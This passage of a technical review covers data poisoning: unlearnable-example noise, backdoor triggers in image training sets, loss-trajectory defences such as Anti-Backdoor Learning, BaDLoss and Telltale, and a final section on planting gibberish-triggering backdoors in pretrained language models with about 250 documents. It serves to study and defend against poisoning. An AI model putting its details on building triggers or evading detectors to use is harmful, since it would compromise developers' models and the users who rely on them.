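The gap between training and held-out loss appears only with a trusted held-out set. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments with sample-wise noise, a network correctly classified 99.99% of a validation set from the same source as its training data, but only 10.02% of clean images.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect of class-wise noise by noting that its pattern correlates with the label only in training, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from one distribution. A comparison using random noise of the same strength supports this explanation, because the harm depended on whether the noise correlated with the label. Random noise drawn separately for each image did little harm, but when every image in a class had the same random pattern, the network stopped learning anything useful after about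 15 epochs (passes through the training data).

They thought sample-wise noise worked differently, since every image has its own pattern with no explicit link to the label. Zhu and colleagues later measured these patterns and found that they resemble one another more within a class than across classes, which suggests that they are linked to the label anyway.

### Mixing in clean data

A developer who gathers data from many sources will rarely get a dataset in which every image is altered. Huang and colleagues therefore added the noise to a random share of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean. They also trained networks on only the clean images. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

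| Share altered | All images, sample-wise noise | All images, class-wise noise | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% | 94.24% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.99% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 91.10% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 87.23% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | 16.42% | none |

With 80% of the images altered, the network reached 86.85% accuracy, but the 10,000 clean images alone were enough for 84.30%. With 40% altered, it lost less than two points. The altered images are still nearly useless for training, and the network can learn the task because enough clean ones remain.

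The average gap therefore shrinks quickly as the share of clean data grows. The minimum held-out loss implied by the error rate falls from 0.55 nats when all the images are altered to 0.09 nats when 80% are. The true losses are higher, but to a developer they would look something like the ordinary overfitting of a network trained on 10,000 images. To notice a problem, the developer would have to know how well a network should do with 50,000.

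Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, offer an explanation for this pattern. Let α, L_clean and L_poison have the same meanings as before, with the altered images as the poisoned ones. One step of gradient descent with step size η moves the parameters against the combined gradient α∇L_poison + (1 − α)∇L_clean. Liu and colleagues assume, and report checking by measurement, that the two gradients are nearly at right angles. The altered images then have no effect on L_clean, and the change in L_clean from one small step is

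−η (1 − α) ‖∇L_clean‖²

At α = 0.8, the clean loss falls a fifth as fast per step as it would on clean data, but it still falls, so longer training can make up the difference. This learning stops altogether only at α = 1. In the experiments, accuracy dropped sharply only once the altered share exceeded 80%, and training on the clean images alone lowered it about as much.

Some kinds of noise lower accuracy even when half the training images are clean. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached 91.16% accuracy by training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 alone. Adding the other half, altered by an earlier method, raised accuracy to 92.51%, but adding it altered by their own method lowered accuracy to 69.68%. Their noise increases the Bayes error (the error rate of the best possible classifier), mostly by moving images towards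 other classes. This makes the labels harder to predict, so the altered images interfere with what the network learns from the clean ones.

A drop of more than 20 points should be visible in held-out loss, but the training loss may differ from that on other unlearnable data. Noise that makes classes overlap has no easy pattern to learn, so training loss could stay high until the network memorises the images.

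### One altered class

An attacker or data owner may also alter every image in just one class. Huang and colleagues did this with the "bird" class of CIFAR-10. With class-wise noise, the trained network misclassified almost all clean test images of birds, while its performance on the other nine classes barely changed. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with their own noise.

Birds make up a tenth of the test set. If the network gets nearly all of them wrong and stays near 95% on everything else, its overall accuracy is about 85%, which could pass for that of a mediocre model. Within the bird class, however, training loss is near zero and held-out loss is very high, just as when the whole dataset is altered. A developer who computes both losses separately for each class would see this at once, even with only 1,000 test images per class.

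With more classes, poor performance on a few of them lowers average accuracy even less. In a face recognition test, Huang and colleagues altered the photographs of 50 people in a training set of 10,575. The network recognised clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. If each person has the same number of test photographs, the alteration lowers overall accuracy by only a third of a percentage point.

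Reading the losses by class works here because every image in the affected classes is altered. It would not help with the diluted datasets in the table above, where every class still has some clean images for the model to learn from.

### When to compare the curves

The size of the gap also changes during training. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 altered versions of CIFAR-10. They recorded the first epoch at which training loss fell below 0.5, and the peak and final accuracy on clean test images. The table shows some of their results.

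| Noise | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Random pixels, one pattern per class | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Four coloured patches per class | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| One tint per class | 75.83% | 74.79% |
| Error-maximising, colour changes only | 87.09% | 86.93% |

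Error-maximising noise, in the first row, changes each image until an already trained network assigns it to another class, but the image keeps its original label. A new network trained on these images probably learns features of the wrong class as signs of the right one, which would explain why its final accuracy is below chance. At epoch 8, however, the new network classified more than half of the clean test images correctly.

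Training loss fell below 0.5 within ten epochs for nearly 85% of the datasets. Peak accuracy tended to be lower the sooner this happened, probably because a network that fits the artefact almost immediately has little error left to learn from, whereas a slower one learns some real features first. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold was arbitrary.

Other researchers have seen the turning point directly. In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that training and test accuracy rose together for about three epochs, then training accuracy jumped and test accuracy fell. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) traced the parameters of a small linear classifier, which first approached the best solution and then drifted away from it.

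A developer should therefore compare training and held-out loss throughout training and keep the full curves. A comparison at a single checkpoint could miss a collapse in held-out accuracy just as training accuracy jumps, a pattern that looks quite different from the slow worsening of ordinary overfitting.

Early stopping, the common practice of keeping the version of the model that does best on held-out data, can hide the collapse. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend it as a simple defence because it would have recovered the 57.30% model, but it requires clean held-out data. If the held-out data comes from the same source as the training set, accuracy on it climbs to nearly 100% along with training accuracy, so early stopping would probably select a model that has fully learned the artefact.

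Some of the 25 datasets produced almost no gap. The colour changes in the last row left final accuracy at 86.93%, and two related methods left it at 83.37% and 80.00%. One of those two methods had made an existing ResNet-18 misclassify every image, so noise that defeats a trained network does not necessarily spoil the training of a new one. The colour changes may have failed because some classes had to share one. Each change shifts red, green and blue up or down by a fixed amount, which allows only eight combinations for ten classes.

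The results also depend on the network and training settings. Zhu and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with one random pattern per class. ResNet-18 finished at 11.02%, but DenseNet-121 finished at 80.63% on the same type of data. When they used smaller step sizes and kept the best epoch, ResNet-18 reached 79.30%. A small gap in one training run is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

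### The shortcut account

These different kinds of noise have similar effects. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for what the types of noise have in common. They separated the noise from the images and trained simple classifiers to predict the class from the noise alone. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, fitted four of five types of noise with 100% accuracy and the fifth with 91.5%, compared with 49.9% for the clean images. The noise is a shortcut, a pattern that is far easier to learn than the images' content and is enough to predict the labels.

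To test whether an easy pattern is enough by itself, they generated random points in separate clusters, one for each class, and converted them into faint image noise. This noise was as effective as optimised noise, and it took seconds to produce for ImageNet, compared with dozens of hours for earlier methods.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, reduced the shortcut to a single pixel. For each class, they searched every pixel position and eight extreme colours for the change that differed most, and most consistently, from the original images. They made that change in every training image of the class. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.01% to 15.56%.

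The images were otherwise intact, and a network trained on clean data classified 99.52% of them correctly. So a solution existed that fitted the training set almost perfectly and would also have worked on clean images, but training on the altered images did not reach it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent's tendency to settle on a solution close to its starting point. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the parameters had moved much less on the one-pixel data than on clean data.

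A shortcut has to be simple but not necessarily linear. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, autoregressive noise left ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 17.18%, although a linear classifier fitted the altered images no better than clean ones. A two-layer network fitted the altered images with 96.75% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues go further and suggest that the noise makes a deep network behave more like a linear model. They designed their noise using only a linear classifier. This took about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, and the noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. They measured linearity by the accuracy a network lost under a simple one-step attack that exploits nearly linear behaviour. With all eight methods they tried, networks lost more accuracy when half the training data was altered than when all of it was clean. This measure is indirect, because a network may become fragile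 for other reasons.

Shortcuts are also specific to a task. Ye and colleagues trained models on a dataset with several tasks, including scene classification and dividing an image into regions, and found that the noise did little harm to performance. A developer may therefore see a large gap between training and held-out loss on one task and no gap on another task that uses the same images.

A network with a high held-out loss may still have learned something useful. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards, showed that small changes to a network's parameters can restore much of the lost accuracy. The noise was once confined to pictures, but the review also lists versions for text, speech, music and video.

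### Detecting unlearnable data without clean data

If the artefact is a shortcut, a very simple model should fit the training data suspiciously well. Zhu and colleagues test for this by training a linear classifier or a two-layer network on the suspect dataset and flagging the dataset if training accuracy exceeds 70%. On clean CIFAR-10, the linear classifier reached 46.53% and the two-layer network 57.33%. With error-minimising noise, both exceeded 99%. The test doesn't require a trusted held-out set, but it does require an idea of how well a simple model should do on clean data of the same kind.

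They also prove that random class-wise noise makes a dataset linearly separable, which means that a linear classifier can label every example correctly, provided the images are large enough. The classifier compares an image with each class's noise pattern. The matching pattern adds to the score at every pixel, while everything else partly cancels out because the signs are random. For N images with d pixel values each, C classes and noise of size ε, the probability of success is at least

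1 − NC (2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

For CIFAR-10 this expression is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The classifier still correctly labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images.

A second test shifts the brightness of every training image up or down by half the full range, which destroys much of the picture but leaves the faint noise pattern usable. It trains a deep network on the shifted images and measures its accuracy on an unshifted split from the same source, again with a threshold of 70%. On clean CIFAR-10, accuracy was 49.08% after the downward shift and 42.12% after the upward one.

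Zhu and colleagues tried both tests on 30 altered datasets made from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The linear classifier missed six datasets, the upward shift missed two, and the two-layer network and the downward shift missed one each. These two missed different datasets, so running both would have caught all 30.

None of the tests flagged any of the three clean datasets, but three datasets are too few to establish a false positive rate. With no false alarms in three trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 63%. False positives are a particular risk on easy datasets. In Khan and Abusager's experiments, logistic regression, a linear classifier, did so well on clean MNIST digits that a rule with a 70% threshold would very probably flag that dataset.

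Strong data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and recolours the training images, also makes the simple-network test fail. With it, the two-layer network reached about 27% on both clean CIFAR-10 and the version with error-minimising noise, so it is better to run the test without such augmentation. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) lists several newer detection methods, including iterative filtering, a detector based on edge pixels and dataset watermarking.

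Mixing in clean data also weakens these tests, but more slowly than it closes the gap. When Zhu and colleagues altered 60% of CIFAR-10, the downward shift still detected all five types of noise they tried, with accuracies between 73% and 79%. At a similar level of dilution, Huang and colleagues' networks scored above 91% on clean test images. With 40% altered, the test detected two of the five types, and with 20% altered it detected only sample-wise error-minimising noise, with an accuracy of 70.73%.

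## Experiments in which a few training images carry a trigger

A backdoor attacker usually alters only a small part of a dataset, often 1% or less, which barely changes the average loss curves. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) planted seven different backdoors in CIFAR-10 at once, poisoning about 8% of the images in total. Accuracy on clean test images fell by less than one percentage point, yet five of the seven triggers worked on more than 90% of the images that carried them.

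The losses of individual images can be much more informative. Early in training, a network might have a loss of 1.0 on a typical clean image and almost zero on a typical poisoned one, a difference of about one nat. A defender does not know which images are poisoned, but can record the loss of every image after every epoch and look for unusual values. This takes little storage, which Alex and colleagues estimate at 72 megabytes for the 1.2 million images of ImageNet over 15 epochs.

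### How quickly networks learn a trigger

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) made nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack. They trained a small image network on each version and plotted the average training loss of clean and poisoned images separately. Six were classic attacks, such as adding a patch to the corner of an image or blending a faint pattern into the whole image. The other three were feature-space attacks, which target the network's internal representation of an image and do not rely on a fixed pattern of pixels.

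With all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones over the first few epochs. With six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly with the other three, which were a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes and two of the feature-space attacks. The loss tended to fall faster for attacks with a higher success rate, and with the patch trigger it fell faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%.

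Li and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of backdoors, because an attacker would need many more poisoned images to make a hard-to-learn trigger work. Their argument is a good reason to expect the network to have learned a successful trigger by the end of training. But a detector needs poisoned images to have a lower loss than clean ones at a particular epoch, and the argument supports that less strongly.

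### Isolating the images with the lowest loss

Li and colleagues give two reasons why a defender cannot simply train for a few epochs and then delete the images with the lowest loss. First, the poisoned images have near-zero loss only on average, so some with a high loss would escape. Several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the defender cannot miss many. Second, after about 20 epochs many clean images also have a low loss, and a cut-off then removes a lot of them.

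The second problem was serious in a test with the patch trigger. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, Li and colleagues took the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss, or 1% of the dataset. Only 26% of them were poisoned, compared with an expected 10% in a random sample.

Anti-Backdoor Learning, their method, is designed to keep the clean images from catching up. For the first 20 epochs it replaces each image's loss ℓ with

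sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

Training lowers an image's loss while it is above 0.5, then raises it if it drops below 0.5, by flipping the sign of the loss. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the image's label a probability of 61%, so clean images stay near that level. The same rule applies to poisoned images, but Li and colleagues argue that the loss on those images falls too fast for the rule to hold it back. With this change, all 500 of the isolated images were poisoned. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 gave the same result, as did tests on two other datasets.

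Deleting those 500 images leaves 4,500 poisoned ones, and when Li and colleagues did this and retrained the network from scratch, the trigger still worked every time. Their method therefore uses the isolated images to remove the backdoor. It trains on the whole dataset for another 60 epochs to recover accuracy, then raises the loss on the isolated images for 20 epochs. All the poisoned images share a trigger and a target label, so breaking the link between them on 500 images also breaks it for the rest. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 3.04%, and accuracy on clean images was 86.11%. Over ten attacks, the average success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%.

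The method isolates 1% of the images whether or not anyone has poisoned the dataset, so it can't be used to determine whether the data contains a backdoor. On clean CIFAR-10 it would isolate 500 clean images, and Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell only from 89.12% to 88.41%. A developer could therefore use it as a precaution with fairly little loss of accuracy.

Alex and colleagues had much less success with a variant of the method. They found the last stage unstable, so they deleted the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained from scratch. They tried this on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks, one at a time and mostly at a poisoning rate of 1%. The average attack success rate was 81.34%, compared with 79.20% without a defence. This is not a replication, because they changed the method, but it suggests that low loss at one point in training is a poor guide to which images to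 delete.

### Triggers that networks learn slowly

*BackdoorBench* tests learning speed more broadly, across several attacks, trigger strengths and poisoning rates. In most cases the loss on poisoned images again fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, especially when the trigger was strong or the poisoning rate was high. Networks also rarely forgot a poisoned image after learning it.

The exceptions involved BadNets, the small patch trigger. In some runs the loss on poisoned training images was no lower than on clean ones, even though the trigger worked very well on test images. The suggested explanation is that data augmentation, such as random cropping, sometimes cuts off a small trigger. The network is then trained on a dog image labelled "airplane" with nothing in the picture to explain the label, so the loss on that image stays high. Li and colleagues trained their backdoored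 networks without augmentation because it weakens the attacks. This may partly explain why they saw no such exceptions.

Anti-Backdoor Learning can fail completely when the trigger is not the easiest thing to learn. *BackdoorBench* describes a run with the label-consistent attack, which distorts the poisoned images and leaves their labels correct. At a poisoning rate of 5%, none of the 500 images that the method isolated was poisoned, although a random selection would have included about 25. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned.

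Class size may explain this sudden change. A clean-label attacker can poison only images of the target class, and each class in CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images. If the rate refers to the whole dataset, 10% means every image of the target class carries the trigger, much like class-wise noise in an unlearnable dataset. At 5%, half of the class has no trigger, and the distortion makes the poisoned half hard to recognise by content.

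Alex and colleagues found that networks learn some triggers faster than clean images and others more slowly. When they planted all seven backdoors together, the loss on images with a single-pixel trigger stayed above the clean loss throughout training. With Narcissus, the clean-label attack that needs only 25 poisoned images, the loss was higher than on clean images until epoch 10 and lower afterwards. Images with a random pattern blended in were harder to learn than clean images at low poisoning rates and easier at high ones.

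In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 Narcissus images, but in their run the loss on those images was always above the clean loss. So the same attack at the same rate can produce different loss trajectories, depending on the network and how the developer trains it.

With partial backdoors too, the loss was often higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. In a partial backdoor, the trigger works only on images of one class. For example, it might make the network classify airplanes as automobiles but have no effect on dogs. To create a partial backdoor, the attacker also adds cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network then has to learn the combination of trigger and airplane, which is harder than learning the trigger alone.

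### Comparing whole trajectories

If poisoned images can have either a high or a low loss, a detector could look for any trajectory that differs from those of clean images. Alex and colleagues built a defence on this idea, called BaDLoss. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. The defender obtains 250 images known to be clean, for example by having people check them, and includes them in the training set.
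2. The defender trains a network for 30 epochs and records the loss of every image after each epoch, skipping epochs in which the average loss suddenly jumps.
3. For every other image, the defender measures how far its loss trajectory is from each of the 250 trusted ones and picks out the 50 nearest.
4. The defender combines those 50 distances into a score, deletes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

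The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. If s_i is the trajectory of image i, its score is

score(i) = sum over the 50 nearest trusted images g of ln(‖s_i − s_g‖ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents the logarithm of zero.

This catches both kinds of trigger because it measures how far an image's losses are from a trusted image's, whether higher or lower. For example, a trusted image might have losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 over three epochs. An image that the network learns quickly might have losses of 1.5, 0.1 and 0.0, and one that it learns slowly might have 2.5, 2.5 and 2.4. Both are at a distance of 1.79 from the trusted image, so they look equally suspicious, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning would isolate only the first.

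BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81.12% to 7.98% when all seven attacks were used at once. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.76% to 88.43%. The eight other defences that Alex and colleagues tried left the attack success rate at 63.44% on average.

The 40% threshold is much larger than the share of poisoned images. Alex and colleagues chose it after testing several thresholds on CIFAR-10 with all seven backdoors in place:

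| Share of images deleted | Accuracy on clean images | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.59% | 82.15% |
| 10% | 91.33% | 82.24% |
| 20% | 90.95% | 60.24% |
| 30% | 89.88% | 33.25% |
| 40% | 88.43% | 11.35% |
| 50% | 85.75% | 6.39% |

The success rate at 40% is higher here than the 7.98% in the main results, although the settings appear to be the same. The difference comes mostly from one attack, the blended random pattern, which suggests that results for single attacks are unstable. In another comparison, the same pattern succeeded 3.26% of the time with one network and 77.53% of the time with a slightly larger one from the same family.

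A perfect score would have ranked all the poisoned images in the top 8%. But deleting the top 10% did not help, so many poisoned images must have ranked below more than a thousand clean ones. Many clean images apparently have unusual trajectories too, perhaps because some are mislabelled or hard to recognise.

The method always deletes the same share of the dataset, so it removes many clean images. Deleting 40% of CIFAR-10 removes 20,000 images. If 8% of the dataset is poisoned, at most 4,000 of the deleted images are poisoned, so at least 16,000, or four in five, are clean. The false positive rate is then at least about 35%. On a clean dataset it would be 40%.

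On larger datasets with less poison, a larger share of the deleted images is clean. In a test on ImageNet, Alex and colleagues poisoned 0.28% of the images, or about 3,400 of 1.2 million. Deleting 40% of the dataset removes 480,000 images, and more than 99% of those must be clean. The repair still worked, reducing the average attack success rate from 88.57% to 15.61%, while accuracy fell from 57.99% to 54.49%.

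BaDLoss deletes a larger share of the clean images in rare classes. On GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs in which some classes have many more images than others, it deleted 25.5% of the clean images in the largest classes but 52.5% in the smallest. Alex and colleagues suggest that networks have less stable losses on classes with few examples. On a dataset of only about 9,500 training images, the patch trigger still worked 35.56% of the time after the defence.

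An attacker who knows how a detector works can generally weaken it. Here, the attacker could choose a trigger and a poisoning rate that make poisoned images follow the same loss trajectories as clean ones.

### Detection without trusted images

Gao and colleagues designed their method, Telltale, for companies that buy data from many contributors and resell it. Such a company may have no trusted images, and it needs to find the poisoned examples without deleting much of the dataset. Telltale also uses the loss trajectory of each example.

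The trajectories of poisoned and clean images are hard to tell apart directly. Gao and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a white square and drew a map on which images with similar trajectories lie close together. The poisoned images were scattered among the clean ones. Telltale therefore processes the trajectories in several steps before grouping them.

The method first trains a network normally until its validation loss stops changing much, then continues for a fixed number of epochs and keeps only the losses from this last stage. In one run of 120 epochs, it kept the losses from epoch 93 onwards. Gao and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images differ more clearly at this stage. Anti-Backdoor Learning instead relies on the first 20 epochs.

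A small neural network then compresses each shortened trajectory into fewer numbers to reduce noise. A Fourier transform rewrites the result as a sum of regular waves, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (its position). Finally, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups images that have enough close neighbours and treats isolated ones as outliers.

The Fourier transform cannot separate the groups by itself, because it preserves the distances between trajectories up to a constant factor. The improvement must come from using amplitudes and phases as separate measurements. For example, two trajectories that fluctuate in the same way at different times have similar amplitudes. But Telltale applies the transform to the compressed numbers, so its waves have no simple meaning in terms of epochs, and the main support for the method is that it worked in tests.

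Those tests suggest that the method needs every step. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, the full method found 99.90% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Without the Fourier transform, it found 83.30% and flagged 40.10% of the clean images. Without the compression step, it found 85.17% and flagged 35.30%.

The choice of clustering algorithm also affects false alarms. Many common algorithms require the user to choose the number of groups in advance. When Gao and colleagues asked for two groups on clean data, one such algorithm flagged 50.97% of the images and another flagged 42.84%, because both had to split the data. DBSCAN does not need the number of groups in advance and can put all the images into one group.

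According to its abstract, Telltale found at least 95.52% of poisoned examples in every evaluation, with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. The tests cover Narcissus and partial backdoors, as well as speech recordings, text and a network that estimates people's ages from photographs.

However, some results in the same paper fall outside these bounds. On clean CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was 1.24%. Against an attack designed to make poisoned and clean images look alike inside the network, Telltale found 95.33% of the poisoned images with a false positive rate of 1.97%. In a test on spoken digits, it found 94.65% of the poisoned samples.

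### How many flags are correct

A false positive rate of 0.61% sounds very low, but clean images greatly outnumber poisoned ones. If a detector finds a share d of the poisoned images and has a false positive rate f, the share of its flags that are correct is

αd / (αd + (1 − α) f)

where α is the poisoning rate. The table applies this to a dataset of 50,000 images, assuming that the detector finds 95.52% of the poisoned ones. It uses both the false positive rate from Telltale's abstract and the higher one measured on clean CIFAR-10.

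| False positive rate | Poisoning rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61% | 1% | 478 | 302 | 61% |
| 0.61% | 0.1% | 48 | 305 | 14% |
| 1.24% | 1% | 478 | 614 | 44% |
| 1.24% | 0.1% | 48 | 619 | 7% |
| 1.24% | 0% | 0 | 620 | 0% |

These figures combine the worst results of different experiments, so Telltale often does better. In the test with a patch on 1% of CIFAR-10, about 86% of its flags would have been correct. In the Narcissus test, however, a single experiment gave a worse result than the first two rows of the table. Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned images but also flagged about 305 clean ones, a false positive rate of 0.61%, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

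The harm from wrongly flagging clean images depends on how the developer uses the flags. Deleting every flagged image is worthwhile because it removes nearly all the poison, and losing 300 clean images out of 50,000 should do little harm. But a company that accused a contributor of sabotage because of a single flag would often be wrong.

The number of flags does not show whether a dataset is poisoned, either. At the rates that Gao and colleagues measured, Telltale would flag about 620 images in clean CIFAR-10, but only about 584 in the version with 500 patched images. Someone who looked at the flagged images could easily tell the two datasets apart, because most of those from the patched version would have the same patch in the same place. Looking at the images would not help if people cannot see the trigger, as in several of the attacks.

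Gao and colleagues examined Telltale's mistakes in two of their tests and found a pattern. The trained network misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale had wrongly flagged. These images may be mislabelled or atypical, so a developer might want to check them anyway. About 60% of the poisoned images that Telltale missed were harmless, in that the backdoored network did not assign them to the attacker's class.

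### Methods that first widen the difference

The methods described so far mostly observe training, although Anti-Backdoor Learning also limits how well the network learns the clean images. Confusion training and ASSET, both from 2023, change the training procedure much more. They use trusted clean data to make the network treat clean and poisoned images as differently as possible.

Confusion training trains a network on the suspect dataset together with trusted images that have random labels. The random labels conflict with what the network would otherwise learn from image content, so it fits clean images poorly. It can still learn the link between a trigger and its target label, because the trusted images have no trigger. Images whose labels the network still predicts correctly are therefore suspicious.

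ASSET first lowers the loss on the trusted images and then raises it on the whole suspect dataset. For clean images, the two steps roughly cancel out because both sets contain clean images. Poisoned images are only in the suspect dataset, so only the second step affects them strongly, and they end up with a high loss. ASSET therefore flags images with high loss, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning flags images with low loss.

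Gao and colleagues compared both methods with Telltale on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images the method found, followed by its false positive rate.

| Test | ASSET | Confusion training | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, 0.05% poisoned | 90.72%, 1.46% | 12.00%, 8.31% | 95.52%, 0.61% |
| Partial backdoor, 2% poisoned | 73.38%, 37.52% | 96.80%, 2.35% | 97.55%, 0.45% |
| Attack designed to hide poison, 0.3% poisoned | 65.34%, 24.61% | 93.45%, 4.90% | 95.33%, 1.97% |
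| Clean dataset | none, 37.02% | none, 6.59% | none, 1.24% |

On clean CIFAR-10, ASSET flagged about 18,500 images and confusion training flagged about 3,300. Gao and colleagues attribute ASSET's result to its assumption that the dataset contains poison. They call confusion training's rate of 6.59% negligible, but if 1% of the images were poisoned, false flags at that rate would far outnumber the 500 poisoned images. Gao and colleagues developed Telltale, so they had more reason to tune it than the other two methods.

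Confusion training probably misses Narcissus because Narcissus builds its trigger from features that a network already associates with the target class. Random labels on trusted images of that class would also contradict the trigger's features, so the network would struggle to fit the poisoned images along with the clean ones.

HARVEY, which Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, introduced, needs no trusted data. Earlier methods of this kind often train a reference network on images that are probably clean. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that it is easier to do the reverse and train a reference network that knows the backdoor and very little else. The procedure has four stages:

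1. It trains an ordinary network for 20 epochs and treats the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspect.
2. It trains a new reference network on the suspect images and then raises the loss on the others. It uses this network to sort the whole dataset again, takes the most suspicious half of the new suspects and repeats the process.
3. It uses the reference network from the first round to rescue clean images from the final group of suspects. This is necessary because the last reference network is so specialised that it also flags most clean images of the target class.
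4. It trains a final network on everything that is no longer suspect.

HARVEY sorts images by reverse cross-entropy, which for a single image equals C (1 − p), where C is a constant and p is the probability the reference network gives the image's label. This loss ranks images in the same order as ordinary cross-entropy but cannot exceed C, so C/2 is a natural threshold. An image is suspect when its loss is below C/2, which means p is above one half. The share of images HARVEY removes can therefore vary with the dataset, whereas BaDLoss always removes the same share.

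In a test with a blended trigger on 10% of CIFAR-10, the sorting stabilized after about ten rounds. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY reduced the attack success rate to below 2% in the worst case, with little loss of accuracy. They tested six attacks on several datasets and network types, mostly at a poisoning rate of 10%.

That favours a method whose first stage depends on poisoned images having a low loss. Narcissus was not among the six attacks, and its images had a higher loss than clean ones throughout training in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Such images could end up in the wrong half at the start, and the reference network would then learn to ignore the trigger.

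No stage of HARVEY checks whether there is a backdoor. On a clean dataset, it would still treat half of the images as suspect, and the reference network would probably specialise in whatever is easiest to learn, such as a very uniform class. The later stages might clear many of those images, but any still suspect at the end would be false positives.

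## Experiments on poisoned language models

Many of the image defences described above track each example's loss over many epochs. This is usually impossible when developers pretrain a language model, which means training it from scratch on a huge collection of text. They go through most of the text only once, so they get a single loss for each document. An attacker may also control a much smaller share of the data than in any of the image experiments. Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset, is more like those experiments and often lasts several epochs.

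### 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. Some of the smaller models were trained on half or double the standard amount for their size. The team ran each combination three times.

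Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is higher for less predictable text. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

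With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poison, a pattern that Manoj and Blum's theorem predicts for much simpler models. The result was similar when Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a different backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

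### The effect on average loss

The poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion training tokens. Even if the loss on poisoned tokens differed from the loss on clean ones by 10 nats, the average training loss would change by about 0.000016 nats. For the 600-million-parameter model, where the same documents make up 0.0035% of its training tokens, it would change by 0.00035 nats.

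No realistic held-out set would be large enough to detect such a change. If the losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the set would need about 140 billion tokens for a difference of 0.000016 nats to equal two standard errors. That is more than half as many tokens as the training set has.

The poison also slightly narrows the gap, the opposite of what a defender would look for, because it raises the average training loss. Random tokens are unpredictable, so the best a model can do after the trigger is to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The gibberish is drawn from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the average loss on it cannot fall much below ln 200,000, or about 12 nats per token. A model without the backdoor does even worse because it gives most of the probability to tokens that would continue ordinary text. Learning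 the backdoor lowers the loss on poisoned documents, but it stays well above the loss on ordinary text, which is typically 2 to 3 nats per token for models of this size.

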